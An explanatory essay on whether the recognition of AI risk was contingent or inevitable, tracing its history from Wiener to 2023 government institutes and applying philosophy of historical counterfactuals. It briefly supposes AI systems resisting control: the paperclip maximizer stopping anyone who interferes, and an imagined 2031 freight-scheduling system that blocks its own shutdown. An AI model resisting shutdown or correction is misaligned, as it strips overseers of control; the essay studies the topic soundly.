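# Was the recognition of AI risk contingent or inevitable?

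## When did AI risk become a recognized problem?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, above all because people lose control of it. For half a century after the first computers, only a few mathematicians, writers and philosophers took it seriously, and most AI researchers who heard of it thought it far-fetched. By the end of 2023, some of the most eminent AI researchers had publicly ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war, Britain had opened a government institute to study the safety of advanced AI, and the United States had announced a similar one. One explanation is that a small group of early advocates brought about this change by arguing the case from about 2000 onwards. Another is that AI systems as capable as those of 2023 would have alarmed researchers and governments anyway.

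Whether the danger is real is a separate question. Recognizing AI risk requires only accepting that it deserves serious work, and someone can accept that while still thinking a catastrophe is unlikely.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford, defines a superintelligence as a mind much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the subject, retells Bostrom's best-known illustration of how the two connect. Someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system then has reason to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. A badly chosen goal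 and enough ability to pursue it are sufficient to cause this harm, even without malice.

### Five levels and their dates

Recognition comes in degrees, and five of them leave traces that anyone can check:

1. Someone states the danger in print.
2. An organization works on it.
3. AI researchers discuss it at their own professional meetings.
4. Substantial money and technical research follow.
5. Leading researchers and governments treat it as a matter of policy.

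| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1993 | Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge warn of machines beyond human control | 1 |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute | 2 |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | 2, now inside a university |
| February 2009 | A panel of AI researchers meets at Asilomar, California | 3 |
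| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | 1 again, for a far larger public |
| 2015 | Researchers meet in Puerto Rico in January; the first large research grants follow in July | 3 and 4 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None by itself |
| 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign public statements; the first government institutes appear | 5 |
| October 2026 | Governments and AI companies negotiate over the risk and disagree about the remedy | 5 |

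Most of these dates are softer than they look.

### From print to organizations

The first level requires only one author and one publisher. In a 1950 book, Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned against handing decisions to machines whose rules of action nobody had examined. Turing told an audience in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some point. In 1965 Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He added a proviso about keeping the first such machine under control. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) quotes him as finding it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". So fifteen years after Wiener's book, a well-read specialist could still think the subject had barely been discussed. Vinge,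 a mathematician and novelist, took up Good's idea in 1993 and named human extinction as a possible result. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote about extinction himself, was not won over. Burden and colleagues recall that in *Our Final Century* he put Vinge at the very edge of the visionary fringe, or beyond it.

The date of the second level is disputed because some accounts list the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under 2000 and others under 2005. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed wiki, Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. Khatchadourian's statement that it "began to operate out of Silicon Valley" in 2005 is correct but could be mistaken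 for a founding date.

The second and more important reason for the confusion is that MIRI, by its own account, was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI rather than to address its dangers. It says Yudkowsky came to see alignment as a problem only between 2000 and 2003. Other accounts date the institute's change of purpose to 2005, and Burden and colleagues think it unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to build such a system itself. The institute was founded in 2000, but the best single date for the start of its work on the danger is probably June 2001, when it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a design for systems that would stay benevolent while they improved themselves.

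The Future of Humanity Institute took longer after its founding to begin substantial work on AI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving members, describes its first major project as a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. In its first years, the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Members talked about AI as a threat to human survival during this period, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Dating organized work on AI risk to "two institutes by 2005" therefore means counting one very small group and another that worked mostly on other subjects.

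### From the fringe to the profession

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, who were prominent researchers. After some months of email and phone calls, they met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. One of the three subgroups discussed the pace of progress and the loss of control.

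The panel's conclusions make 2009 an awkward milestone. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup even suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Yet the panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that he could not claim to be ninety-nine per cent certain of fifty safe years. Selman remembered a different mood, in which the subject was interesting and academic but "not going to happen". The profession therefore discussed AI risk in 2009, but mostly to set it aside.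 That reaches the third level on a loose reading, but perhaps only gets halfway there on a strict one, which requires researchers to accept that the problem deserves work.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. The book brought an existing argument to a mass readership, but that did not mean it had persuaded the people who build AI systems. Some of those people did shift their position soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held a conference from 2 to 5 January 2015, and the programme on its page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how much the mix of participants had changed since the 2009 panel met at Asilomar. The organizing committee included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, both chairs of the 2009 panel and the two researchers who wrote the standard AI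 textbook. An afternoon session asked whether the intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with Bostrom, Selman and Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky and Vinge on the discussion panel. At least five of the twenty-five panelists from 2009 appear in the group photograph.

Accounts from 2015 differ on how much the profession agreed about AI risk. Kumar's (2015) *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, written for the Future of Life Institute, described "widespread agreement" among leading researchers and pointed to the open letter that the institute had issued that January. In November, Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, was calling the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex".

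Both descriptions can be accurate, because signing the letter committed a researcher to so little. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the printed version of the letter, called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely" and listed fields from economics and law to computer security. A researcher could sign it with driverless cars in mind. Selman's estimate falls between the two descriptions. In the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, that more of them now saw human-level AI approaching, and that they had no consensus on what to do about it.

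The funding is easier to date. In the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, most of it from a $10 million pledge by Musk and the rest from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. Only part of that money was for work on AI risk in the strict sense. One grant went to a MIRI researcher for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but others covered the economic effects of AI, human control over weapons, and systems that explain their decisions. Larger grants for the narrower subject came later. The wiki timeline lists Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI of $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. Still, 2015 is a fair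 date for the fourth level, because that year university computer scientists could apply for substantial funds under the heading of AI safety.

### 2023 and after

Officials had heard the argument before 2023. By the end of 2015, Bostrom had addressed a presidential commission in Washington and spoken at the United Nations. These were invitations to one speaker, though, and neither led to a new public body.

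OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, on 30 November 2022. Within a year, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, leading researchers and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, Britain had hosted an international summit, and the first government AI safety institutes had been set up. MIRI's own history says ChatGPT "sparked" a discussion of human extinction that reached far more people than any earlier one. This carries some weight because MIRI had been doing advocacy for twenty years and had good reason to claim the discussion as its own achievement. However, MIRI did not say that the discussion would have turned to extinction without earlier work on the subject.

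As of October 2026, recognition remains at the fifth level. Governments raise AI risk with one another and with AI companies, and leading developers treat loss of control as a practical problem in their own work. They disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it. MIRI considers its efforts a failure and wants all AI development stopped until someone solves alignment.

Wiener's book and the British institute are 73 years apart, and a case can be made for almost any of the dates between them. The choice of level also affects the argument about causes. Someone thinking of the second level sees a handful of named people, one small institute and a few donors, and concludes that it might all have gone otherwise. Someone thinking of the fifth is struck by how closely the statements and the institutes followed a product that millions of people had used. The two may be arguing about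 different events. It is quite possible that the danger was bound to appear in print but that government policy on it almost didn't happen, or the reverse.

With that caution, the rival answers to the larger question run as follows.

Recognition of AI risk was contingent, meaning that a slightly different past would have produced a different outcome. An impressive chatbot reached the public in late 2022, and a chatbot can raise many worries, such as lost jobs, cheating at school and false news. People also thought of losing control of AI because a small number of advocates had spent two decades developing the argument, founding organizations, training researchers and finding donors. Without a few of those advocates, the same chatbot would have led to policy about the other worries, and AI risk might have stayed where it was in 2009, when experts had considered it and set it aside.

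Recognition of AI risk was inevitable, since many different histories would have led to it. The worry follows from the field's aim, because anyone who asks what happens when machines outthink people soon asks how to control them. Wiener, Turing and Good did so long before there was an institute to prompt them. Researchers reasonably put the question off while their systems were weak. Once the systems were strong, leading scientists and governments took it up within months, and they would have done so even if nobody had founded an institute in 2000.

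## What does it mean to call recognition contingent or inevitable?

Both of these answers compare the actual past with slightly different ones. Yemima Ben-Menahem, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used this comparison to define contingency in *Historical contingency* (1997). An outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, the state of things from which the events leading to it began. It is highly contingent if a small change in those conditions would have produced a different kind of outcome, and close to inevitable, or "necessary" in her vocabulary, if many different starting points would have led to the same kind. Most events lie somewhere in between.

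Historians and social scientists often mean something else by "contingency". *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* (Ballinger 2008) lists eight uses, including chance, free will, unpredictability and simple dependence, and quotes writers who mix several of them. The most harmful confusion is treating contingency as chance and inevitability as determinism. Someone who believes that every event has a cause may then wrongly conclude that recognition of AI risk was bound to come.

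### Why contingency is not chance

An outcome can involve chance without being contingent. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher of biology John Beatty gives the example of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from many different points, and you can't tell which one from where it ended up. Even if someone dropped it in blindfolded, so that its starting point was a matter of chance, it would still end up at the bottom.

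In *Nature and history*, a dissertation on how historians explain science, Bouterse (2016) uses timelines to show how an outcome can be contingent without chance. In a deterministic world, each state of affairs allows only one later state, so a timeline never forks, but we can still compare timelines that start from different states. Outcomes are contingent where timelines that begin close together drift far apart, and inevitable where timelines that begin far apart converge.

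Bouterse applies this to the First World War. Suppose the state of the world a century earlier had already settled that Archduke Franz Ferdinand would die on 28 June 1914. A historian can still ask whether the war would have happened if the Archduke had survived. The war was inevitable in Ben-Menahem's sense if it would have happened anyway, and contingent if it would not. Determinism is compatible with either answer. Her definition also doesn't depend on free will. We can ask what would have followed if Yudkowsky had done something else in 2000, whether or not he was free to do so.

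Bouterse allows only imagined changes to history that the known facts about a time and place do not rule out. Caesar could have stayed on his own side of the Rubicon, but he could not have worn a watch, even though no law of physics forbids it. By the same test, Peter Thiel could have kept his money in the winter of 2005–06, but Good could not have tried a modern chatbot in 1965.

A contingent event can also have a good explanation. The sociologist Bruno Latour, one of Bouterse's examples, denied that Louis Pasteur's doctrines were bound to be accepted, but explained at length how Pasteur had won over one group after another. Anyone who thinks recognition of AI risk was contingent can likewise accept that it had causes and name them.

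### Two ways of being contingent

Beatty separates two senses of "contingent". An event is contingent per se if it might not have happened even with everything before it unchanged. It is contingent upon an earlier event if it depended on that event. He illustrates the per se sense with a computer simulation of a population of 100 without natural selection. Two runs start from the same gene frequencies and end with different ones. Ben-Menahem's definition fits the second sense because it concerns what happens when the starting conditions change.

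Beatty ties contingency per se to real indeterminism. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, object that historians don't need to take a position on whether the world is indeterministic. They argue that people know only part of what led up to an event, which is reason enough to trace how it came about. On this view, saying that an event "might not have happened" can simply mean that nothing known about the situation beforehand settled whether it would.

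Anyone who argues that recognition of AI risk was contingent needs both senses. Suppose that governments took up the subject in 2023 only because somebody had founded an institute in 2000. Recognition was then contingent on the institute. But if several other people were ready to found a similar one, recognition depended on something that was almost bound to happen in some form. Conversely, the founding may have been a fluke that made little difference to what came later.

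Probabilities make this easier to see. Ereshefsky and Turner, explaining the work of the philosopher Eric Desjardins, take a path with two steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The probability of reaching the end is 0.25, and if the probability of the first step falls to 0.2, that of reaching the end falls to 0.1. Their path has only one route to its end, whereas recognition may have had a second route that bypassed the institute. Write F for the founding and R for recognition:

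P(R) = P(F) × P(R given F) + P(not F) × P(R given not F)

The difference between the probability of recognition with the institute and the probability without it measures how much the institute mattered. If these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 (invented figures), the institute helped, but recognition was likely either way. If they were 0.9 and 0.1, recognition was unlikely without it. So evidence that the early advocates made a difference does not show that recognition would have failed without them.

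### Could science have turned out differently?

Philosophers have argued about contingency most carefully in the case of science. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have contained or implied them. The sociologist Andrew Pickering thinks not. He argues that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks, the particles that in current theory make up protons and neutrons. The physicist Steven Weinberg believed that reality pulls research towards a single final theory wherever the research begins.

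Hacking leaned towards Weinberg's side. *State of the field*, Kinzel's survey of the debate, reports that he gave himself a 2 on a scale from 1 (strong belief in inevitability) to 5 (strong belief in contingency). He thought that history and culture influence which questions scientists find worth asking, but that once they have answered a question satisfactorily, the answer is inevitable to a meaningful degree.

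Léna Soler, a French philosopher of science, asked how different an alternative science must be for the difference to matter. Soler (2006), in *Contingence ou inévitabilité des résultats de notre science?*, requires irreconcilable differences between two bodies of work that both deserve the name of physics. This excludes the possibility that humans might never have done physics at all, which nobody denies. It also excludes cases where other physicists ask other questions and find other answers, since people could add the two sets of answers together. In later papers she called the required differences irreducible and added a condition about time. She argued that the dispute eventually comes down to whether the two sciences would converge in the long run and how long that would take.

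Hacking's scale treats contingency as a single quantity. In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Martin (2013) argues that it is not. One person may think that scientists' methods could have been different but that their interpretation of the data could not, while another may think the opposite. It would be meaningless to ask which of them believes in more contingency. Martin thinks they should instead say how science is contingent, which part of it is contingent, and what that part is contingent upon. He distinguishes five kinds of parts: the everyday details of scientists' lives, their social institutions, their methods, their interpretations of data, and their theories.

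He calls contingency in the everyday details "trivial". For example, if the Braggs, a family of physicists, had gone into sheep shearing, X-ray crystallography would have developed differently, and scientists would probably have discovered the structure of DNA in a different way. Weinberg could accept this without embarrassment, because such accidents change how science develops but leave open whether it reaches the same results.

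Kinzel doubts that historical evidence can settle the dispute, but she offers a way to state its claims precisely. A full claim answers four questions:

- **Possibility:** Could the alternative really have arisen, or is it merely free of contradiction? If it could have arisen, was this because events were unpredictable or because they depended on something that could have been different? And does the claim concern a single decision or the long run?
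- **Type:** Is the alternative a theory, a method, a technology, a social structure or something else?
- **Assessment:** Was the alternative as successful as actual science, or good by some other standard?
- **Relation:** Is the alternative incompatible with actual science, or would the two have converged?

The historian Peter Bowler's claim about Darwin shows why it helps to keep these separate. Bowler argues that if Darwin had not written *On the Origin of Species*, late nineteenth-century biologists would have had no theory of natural selection and would mostly have believed that evolution progresses towards a goal. This alternative is a theory that conflicts with actual biology and could really have arisen, and whether it did depended on one book. But Bowler does not claim that it would have been equally successful, so Hacking's definition, which requires equal success, would exclude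 his case, although most people would call it a clear example of contingency.

### What changes when the outcome is recognition

Hacking's question is about results that are correct. Recognition of AI risk is a change in what people believe, so it can happen before anyone has shown that the danger is real, and even if the danger is not real. The question therefore needs adjusting, and Bouterse has already done part of this for historians. Historians want to explain why scientists came to believe something, and they can do that without first judging whether an alternative would have been as successful.

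An inevitable belief can therefore be false. Bouterse notes that natural phenomena may be necessary causes of some false beliefs. The sun's daily path across the sky is a good candidate, since it led people in many places to think that the sun moves around the Earth. Kinzel points out that inevitability can also have social causes. If nearly every possible past leads to alarm about AI, that might be because capable systems really do behave dangerously, which would support the alarm, or because people readily fear machines that talk, which would not.

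A claim can also be true even if its acceptance was contingent. Geologists came to accept continental drift after the United States Navy began to pay for research on the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s, an example Martin takes from the philosopher Howard Sankey. Their acceptance depended on a submarine programme, but the continents had been moving all along. Likewise, if recognition of AI risk turns out to have depended on a few donors, that will not show that the danger is imaginary.

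Hacking's own compromise applies to AI risk better than the rest of the debate does. He thought that what is contingent in science is which questions scientists treat as live, and recognizing a risk is largely a matter of treating a question as live. So even a philosopher who thinks the findings of physics were close to inevitable could consistently think that recognition of AI risk was not. Calling it inevitable would require some other reason, such as the pressure that working AI systems put on the people who build and govern them.

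Soler's conditions fit AI risk less well. Her long-run test is sensible for quarks, whose properties don't depend on when physicists find them, but a warning is useful only if it comes in time. If recognition was certain to arrive eventually but could easily have come thirty years later, a government would consider that delay a large difference, while Soler's test would show none. Her demand for irreconcilable differences is also too strict here. One government might see advanced AI mainly as a weapon criminals could use, and another mainly as a system that could escape control. These views are compatible, but the two governments would probably hire different experts and write different rules. Much of what Martin dismisses as trivial for the content of science is therefore the main subject of dispute in the case of AI risk.

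Recognition of AI risk can also influence AI development. The continents would have moved whatever geologists believed, but people build AI systems, and some of them had heard the argument about losing control before they built their most powerful ones. DeepMind's founders, for example, took part in the Puerto Rico conference in 2015. If the argument changed which projects such people chose, then the rise in capabilities was not a wholly independent cause of recognition.

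Any claim of inevitability has conditions. Even Weinberg conceded that particle physics could stop if governments stopped paying for it. The usual condition for AI risk is that capabilities keep rising, which is reasonable, but adding too many conditions makes the claim empty. Hacking warns of this with the example of Ole Rømer, who in the seventeenth century put the speed of light at about 140,000 miles per second, when the correct figure is about 186,000. Saying that Rømer would have found the correct figure with modern instruments and no mistakes is close to saying that people who do the same things get the same answers. It would be just as empty to say that recognition of AI risk was inevitable given systems like those of 2023 and experts who were ready to be alarmed by them.

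### Occurrence, date, form and people

An event can be inevitable under one description and contingent under another. A large war between European powers in the early twentieth century may be hard to avoid in most versions of the past, while one that begins in the summer of 1914 is easy to avoid. *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (2016), a paper on how historians use such comparisons, argues that claims about what would have happened are sensitive to how the event is described, but that evidence can still count for or against them.

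Martin asks how something was contingent, what it was contingent upon, and which part of it was contingent. Recognition of AI risk was contingent in Ben-Menahem's sense if it was sensitive to small changes in the past. People give many answers about what it was contingent upon, from the early advocates to the release of ChatGPT. The third question has to be asked separately about whether the risk was recognized, when, in what form, and who brought that about.

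| Claim | Inevitable if | Contingent if |
|---|---|---|
| **Occurrence:** recognition would have come at some time | nearly all nearby pasts lead to it sooner or later | in many nearby pasts it never comes |
| **Date:** it would have come by 2023 | nearly all nearby pasts reach it by then | small changes delay it beyond 2023 |
| **Form:** it would have centred on loss of control and extinction | nearly all nearby pasts in which it comes give it this form | small changes give it another focus |
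| **People:** it would have come through the early advocates and those they influenced | nearly all nearby pasts in which it comes run through them | small changes let others bring it about |

Each claim also needs to specify a level of recognition, since the answer may differ between a printed warning and a government institute. "Nearby" means close to the actual past and possible by Bouterse's test.

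If recognition might never have come, it might not have come by 2023 either. But its date could be contingent even if it was bound to come eventually. The claim that recognition was inevitable by a given date is easier to defend for later dates, and may be safe for 2060 but not for 2023. The form recognition took and the people involved can only be compared across possible pasts in which recognition happens. Someone could therefore think that recognition was unlikely but that, if it came, it was bound to centre on loss of control.

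To see how only the occurrence of recognition could be inevitable, suppose that capable AI systems sooner or later resist correction in ways their operators cannot overlook. In the actual past, recognition came in 2023, led by eminent researchers and company heads who warned of extinction. Now imagine that Yudkowsky becomes a novelist and Bostrom stays with the ethics of human enhancement. Chatbots still arrive in the early 2020s, and governments write rules about cheating and false news. Then, in 2031, a system that schedules freight trains blocks its own shutdown for two days. Railway engineers and insurers investigate, and within a few years ministries treat loss of control as a branch of industrial safety. If nearly every other nearby past also contains such an accident, with a different date and different investigators, then the occurrence of recognition was inevitable, but its date,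 form and people were contingent.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls this type of account a "robust process explanation", as Ereshefsky and Turner report. It explains an outcome by pressures on a whole population, so no individual's decision matters much. One of his examples is a theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability, whoever rules them.

A delay in recognition can also change the form it takes, because the order of events matters. Trizio, in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, retells a case from the philosopher James Cushing. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics that made the same predictions as the standard one but gave every particle a definite position at all times. By then the standard version was well established. Cushing argues that physicists could have worked out Bohm's version in the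 1920s with a few results already within their reach. They might well have preferred it then, because it was closer to the classical physics they knew. The order of events could matter in the same way for recognition of AI risk. If ministries had already classified loss of control as an industrial safety problem, a philosopher who presented an argument about superintelligence in 2035 would have had to persuade officials who thought they understood the problem.

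## How can a claim about what would have happened be tested?

Nobody can observe how physics would have developed if Bohm's theory had become the standard quantum mechanics, or what 2023 would have looked like without the early advocates. The historian E. H. Carr thought such speculation entertaining but useless, because writers choose a turning point arbitrarily, guess what would have followed, and arrive at the interpretation they already preferred. The political scientist Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, accepts that this is a real temptation. But he argues that historians cannot do without counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened had some past event been different, because nearly every claim about causes implies one. For example, someone who credits the early advocates with the recognition of AI risk is usually suggesting that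 things would have gone differently without them.

### Rules for changing the past

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out the first systematic rules for judging historical counterfactuals, and Levy's list builds on theirs. To see what the rules require, suppose that Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, had never come to see alignment as a problem.

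This is a good starting point because it changes very little, which Tetlock and Belkin call a "minimal rewrite" of history. Levy's examples include the 2000 American presidential election, which Al Gore would have won with slightly different ballots in Florida. He adds that the best rewrites replace an unlikely event with a more likely one. The assassination of Franz Ferdinand qualifies because the plot was more likely to fail than succeed. Yudkowsky's change of mind may qualify too, since he had just founded an institute to speed up AI development.

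Removing all the early advocates is a much larger change. Levy discusses a similar case, the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Whatever could have made it a democracy by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy itself. Likewise, whatever prevented a whole community from worrying about advanced AI, such as less money or less enthusiasm for technology in California, might also have changed the AI industry.

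The historian Paul Schroeder thinks that neither major nor minor rewrites of history can explain what really happened, because major ones change too much and minor ones change too little. Levy replies that small events sometimes have very large consequences, and that it is also useful to learn that a particular change would have made no difference.

The imagined change must also be consistent with everything the writer holds fixed. Philosophers call this requirement "cotenability". The economic historian Robert Fogel broke it in a study of how the American economy would have grown without railroads. He supposed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railroads. A writer on AI risk could make a similar mistake by removing the early advocates but keeping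 every AI company exactly as it was, which assumes that the advocates had no effect on those companies.

Each step from the change to the supposed outcome needs its own support. If Yudkowsky had kept his original aim, four other things would have had to happen for governments to ignore AI risk in 2023: Bostrom writing a less persuasive book or none at all, Musk keeping his $10 million, fewer researchers entering the subject, and the eminent scientists of 2023 staying silent. If each of these steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the chance of all four is only 41%. This is why Levy distrusts long chains and considers short-range predictions safer. We can say with some confidence that the Future of Life Institute would have given out less money in 2015 without Musk's pledge, but a prediction from 2000 to 2023 is far less reliable.

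There is evidence about the separate steps. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion, the errors of American intelligence and Saddam Hussein's probable behaviour, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war with Iraq too if he had been president. Levy uses this case to show that a counterfactual can support inevitability as well as contingency. The election could easily have gone the other way, but its result may have made little difference to the war.

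Harvey's conclusion also shows why a historian must ask who or what would have taken the place of a supposed cause. Many historians treat the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, since anyone who missed one could catch the next.

People may also fill a gap deliberately. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Franz Ferdinand had survived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy answers that German leaders would have foreseen this and had even more reason to fight before it happened. He thinks both accounts should be judged by the same rules, because rejecting one alternative history means preferring another.

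Finally, both the change and its supposed result must be plausible given what we know about the period and how the world works. Plausibility is easier to judge in political history than in the history of science. We can imagine Europe without the First World War in some detail, but to imagine a successful physics without quarks, we would have to work out much of that physics ourselves. Recognition of AI risk is closer to the political case, because it consists mostly of books, grants, meetings and public statements, and we know roughly how those come about.

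### Biology without Darwin

Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013), a history of biology without Darwin, follows these rules. Bowler supposes that Darwin did not return from his voyage on the *Beagle* in the 1830s. This is a minimal rewrite, since a young man could easily have died on such a voyage, and his death would have left the rest of British science almost unchanged. The next step, that nobody would have published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, is hard to dispute.

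The outcome is plausible too. In Bowler's alternative history, most biologists accept theories of goal-directed evolution, which had many supporters in the real nineteenth century. He thinks the theory of natural selection would still have emerged, but decades later.

Bowler's argument is weakest on whether someone else would have done Darwin's work. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently and sent Darwin an essay about it in 1858. If Wallace could have taken Darwin's place, Darwin's death would have made little difference, so Bowler has to argue that Wallace was in no position to produce and defend the complete theory. Other historians have suggested that natural selection was "in the air" because it resembled the competition that industrial Britain admired, so somebody from a similar background would have proposed it.

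If Bowler is right, the acceptance of evolution was close to inevitable, but the theory of natural selection arrived when it did because of Darwin. Kidd notes more generally in *Other Histories, Other Sciences* that someone can think the end results of science are inevitable and the paths to them highly contingent. The recognition of AI risk may also have been inevitable even though the path to it was contingent, and the argument for this would again depend on comparing the people who did the work with those who might have replaced them.

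### When a second cause is waiting

Suppose two children throw stones at a bottle. The first child's stone breaks it, and the second child's flies through the same spot a moment later. The first stone caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, which happens when one cause produces an outcome before a second cause can.

In cases of pre-emption, two claims that seem to conflict can both be true. The early advocates may have brought about recognition of AI risk, and capable AI systems may have been about to do so anyway. Levy points out that knowing one cause is sufficient for an outcome doesn't tell us what would happen without it, because another cause may also be sufficient.

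The two claims therefore need different evidence. Letters, grant records and researchers' own accounts can show that the advocates' arguments reached the people who acted on them. To learn whether AI risk would have been recognized without the advocates, we have to look elsewhere, for example at people who reached the same worry independently, or at other dangers that became recognized without early advocates. Proof that the advocates weren't needed would not show that they had no influence.

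A related mistake is to give all the credit to whatever came last. Levy compares it to blaming a lost football game on a pass dropped near the end, when many earlier plays also contributed. ChatGPT was released shortly before the public statements of 2023, but that timing alone does not make it a more important cause than the twenty years of argument that preceded it.

### Hindsight and the burden of proof

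People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. This hindsight bias makes history look more inevitable than it was. Levy's example is the end of the Cold War, which seemed very improbable until it happened and bound to happen afterwards. He reports that thinking through alternative scenarios somewhat reduces the bias.

However, a vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is. A freight-scheduling system that blocks its own shutdown in 2031 is easy to picture, but the more details a story has, the less likely it is that all of them would come true. Levy also finds it ironic that some writers use a counterfactual to argue that history is contingent and then describe what would have followed as if it were certain.

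Records made before the outcome partly protect against hindsight. The AAAI panel's skepticism in 2009 shows that prominent researchers did not then think loss of control would obviously need urgent attention. But the panel was judging the danger, not forecasting whether governments would take it seriously once AI systems improved, and its members might have answered that question differently.

Kinzel's deeper worry is that each side can explain away any evidence the other produces. A believer in contingency might point to an abandoned theory that could have succeeded. The historian Gregory Radick, for example, argues that the study of inheritance could have grown out of biometry, a rival to Mendel's genetics. A believer in inevitability can reply that scientists had good reasons to abandon biometry, or that nothing interesting would have come of it.

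Cases in which scientists seem to reach the same result independently don't settle the question in favor of inevitability either. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, rediscovered Mendel's laws, apparently independently. Radick argues that they shared influences and had all known of Mendel's work earlier in their research. He also doubts that they found the same theory, since their principles only partly matched Mendel's conclusions. Kinzel agrees with Soler that people have to choose a side before they can say what such episodes prove.

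The same thing could happen with AI risk. If a country built capable AI systems and nobody there worried about losing control of them, a believer in inevitability could say the worry would come later. If a scientist said he had started worrying on his own, a believer in contingency could look for earlier contact with the advocates' arguments, and would often find some.

Kinzel's worry is less serious for claims with a date. Someone who says recognition would have come by 2023 cannot defend that claim by saying it would have come eventually. Evidence can also make a claim more or less probable without forcing everyone to accept it, which is as much as historians can usually expect.

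If the evidence is inconclusive, a lot depends on who has to prove their case. Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, observes that philosophers and scientists usually place the burden on believers in contingency. Hacking expressed the demand as "put up or shut up": show us a successful alternative science, or stop talking about one. Aylward, a historian and philosopher of science, considers three possible reasons for treating inevitability as the default:

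- **Reality guides science.** The world is a certain way, so good research will eventually discover it. Aylward replies that past scientists also believed in successful theories that their successors discarded, and that nobody has shown that very different research traditions must converge.
- **Evidence allows only one rational choice.** Scientists who reason well would then all accept the same result. But if a test contradicts a theory, they can often choose between giving up the theory and giving up some background assumption. Aylward thinks that nobody has yet ruled out this flexibility.
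- **The idea was in the air.** Social conditions had made it ready for discovery. Aylward asks whether those conditions were themselves inevitable. If they were not, then the idea was inevitable only given something contingent, which is a rather empty claim. If they were, the claim has grown into one about human history as a whole.

The last of these is close to the usual argument about AI risk, with rising capabilities in place of social conditions. It is also an example of what the sociologist Steve Fuller calls overdeterminism, the view that an outcome had to happen but could have happened in a different way. On this view, people would have come to recognize AI risk somehow, with or without MIRI. Fuller's opposite term is underdeterminism, the view that an earlier event could have failed to happen but that, once it did happen, the outcome had to follow. On that view, nobody had to found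 MIRI, but recognition was certain once somebody had.

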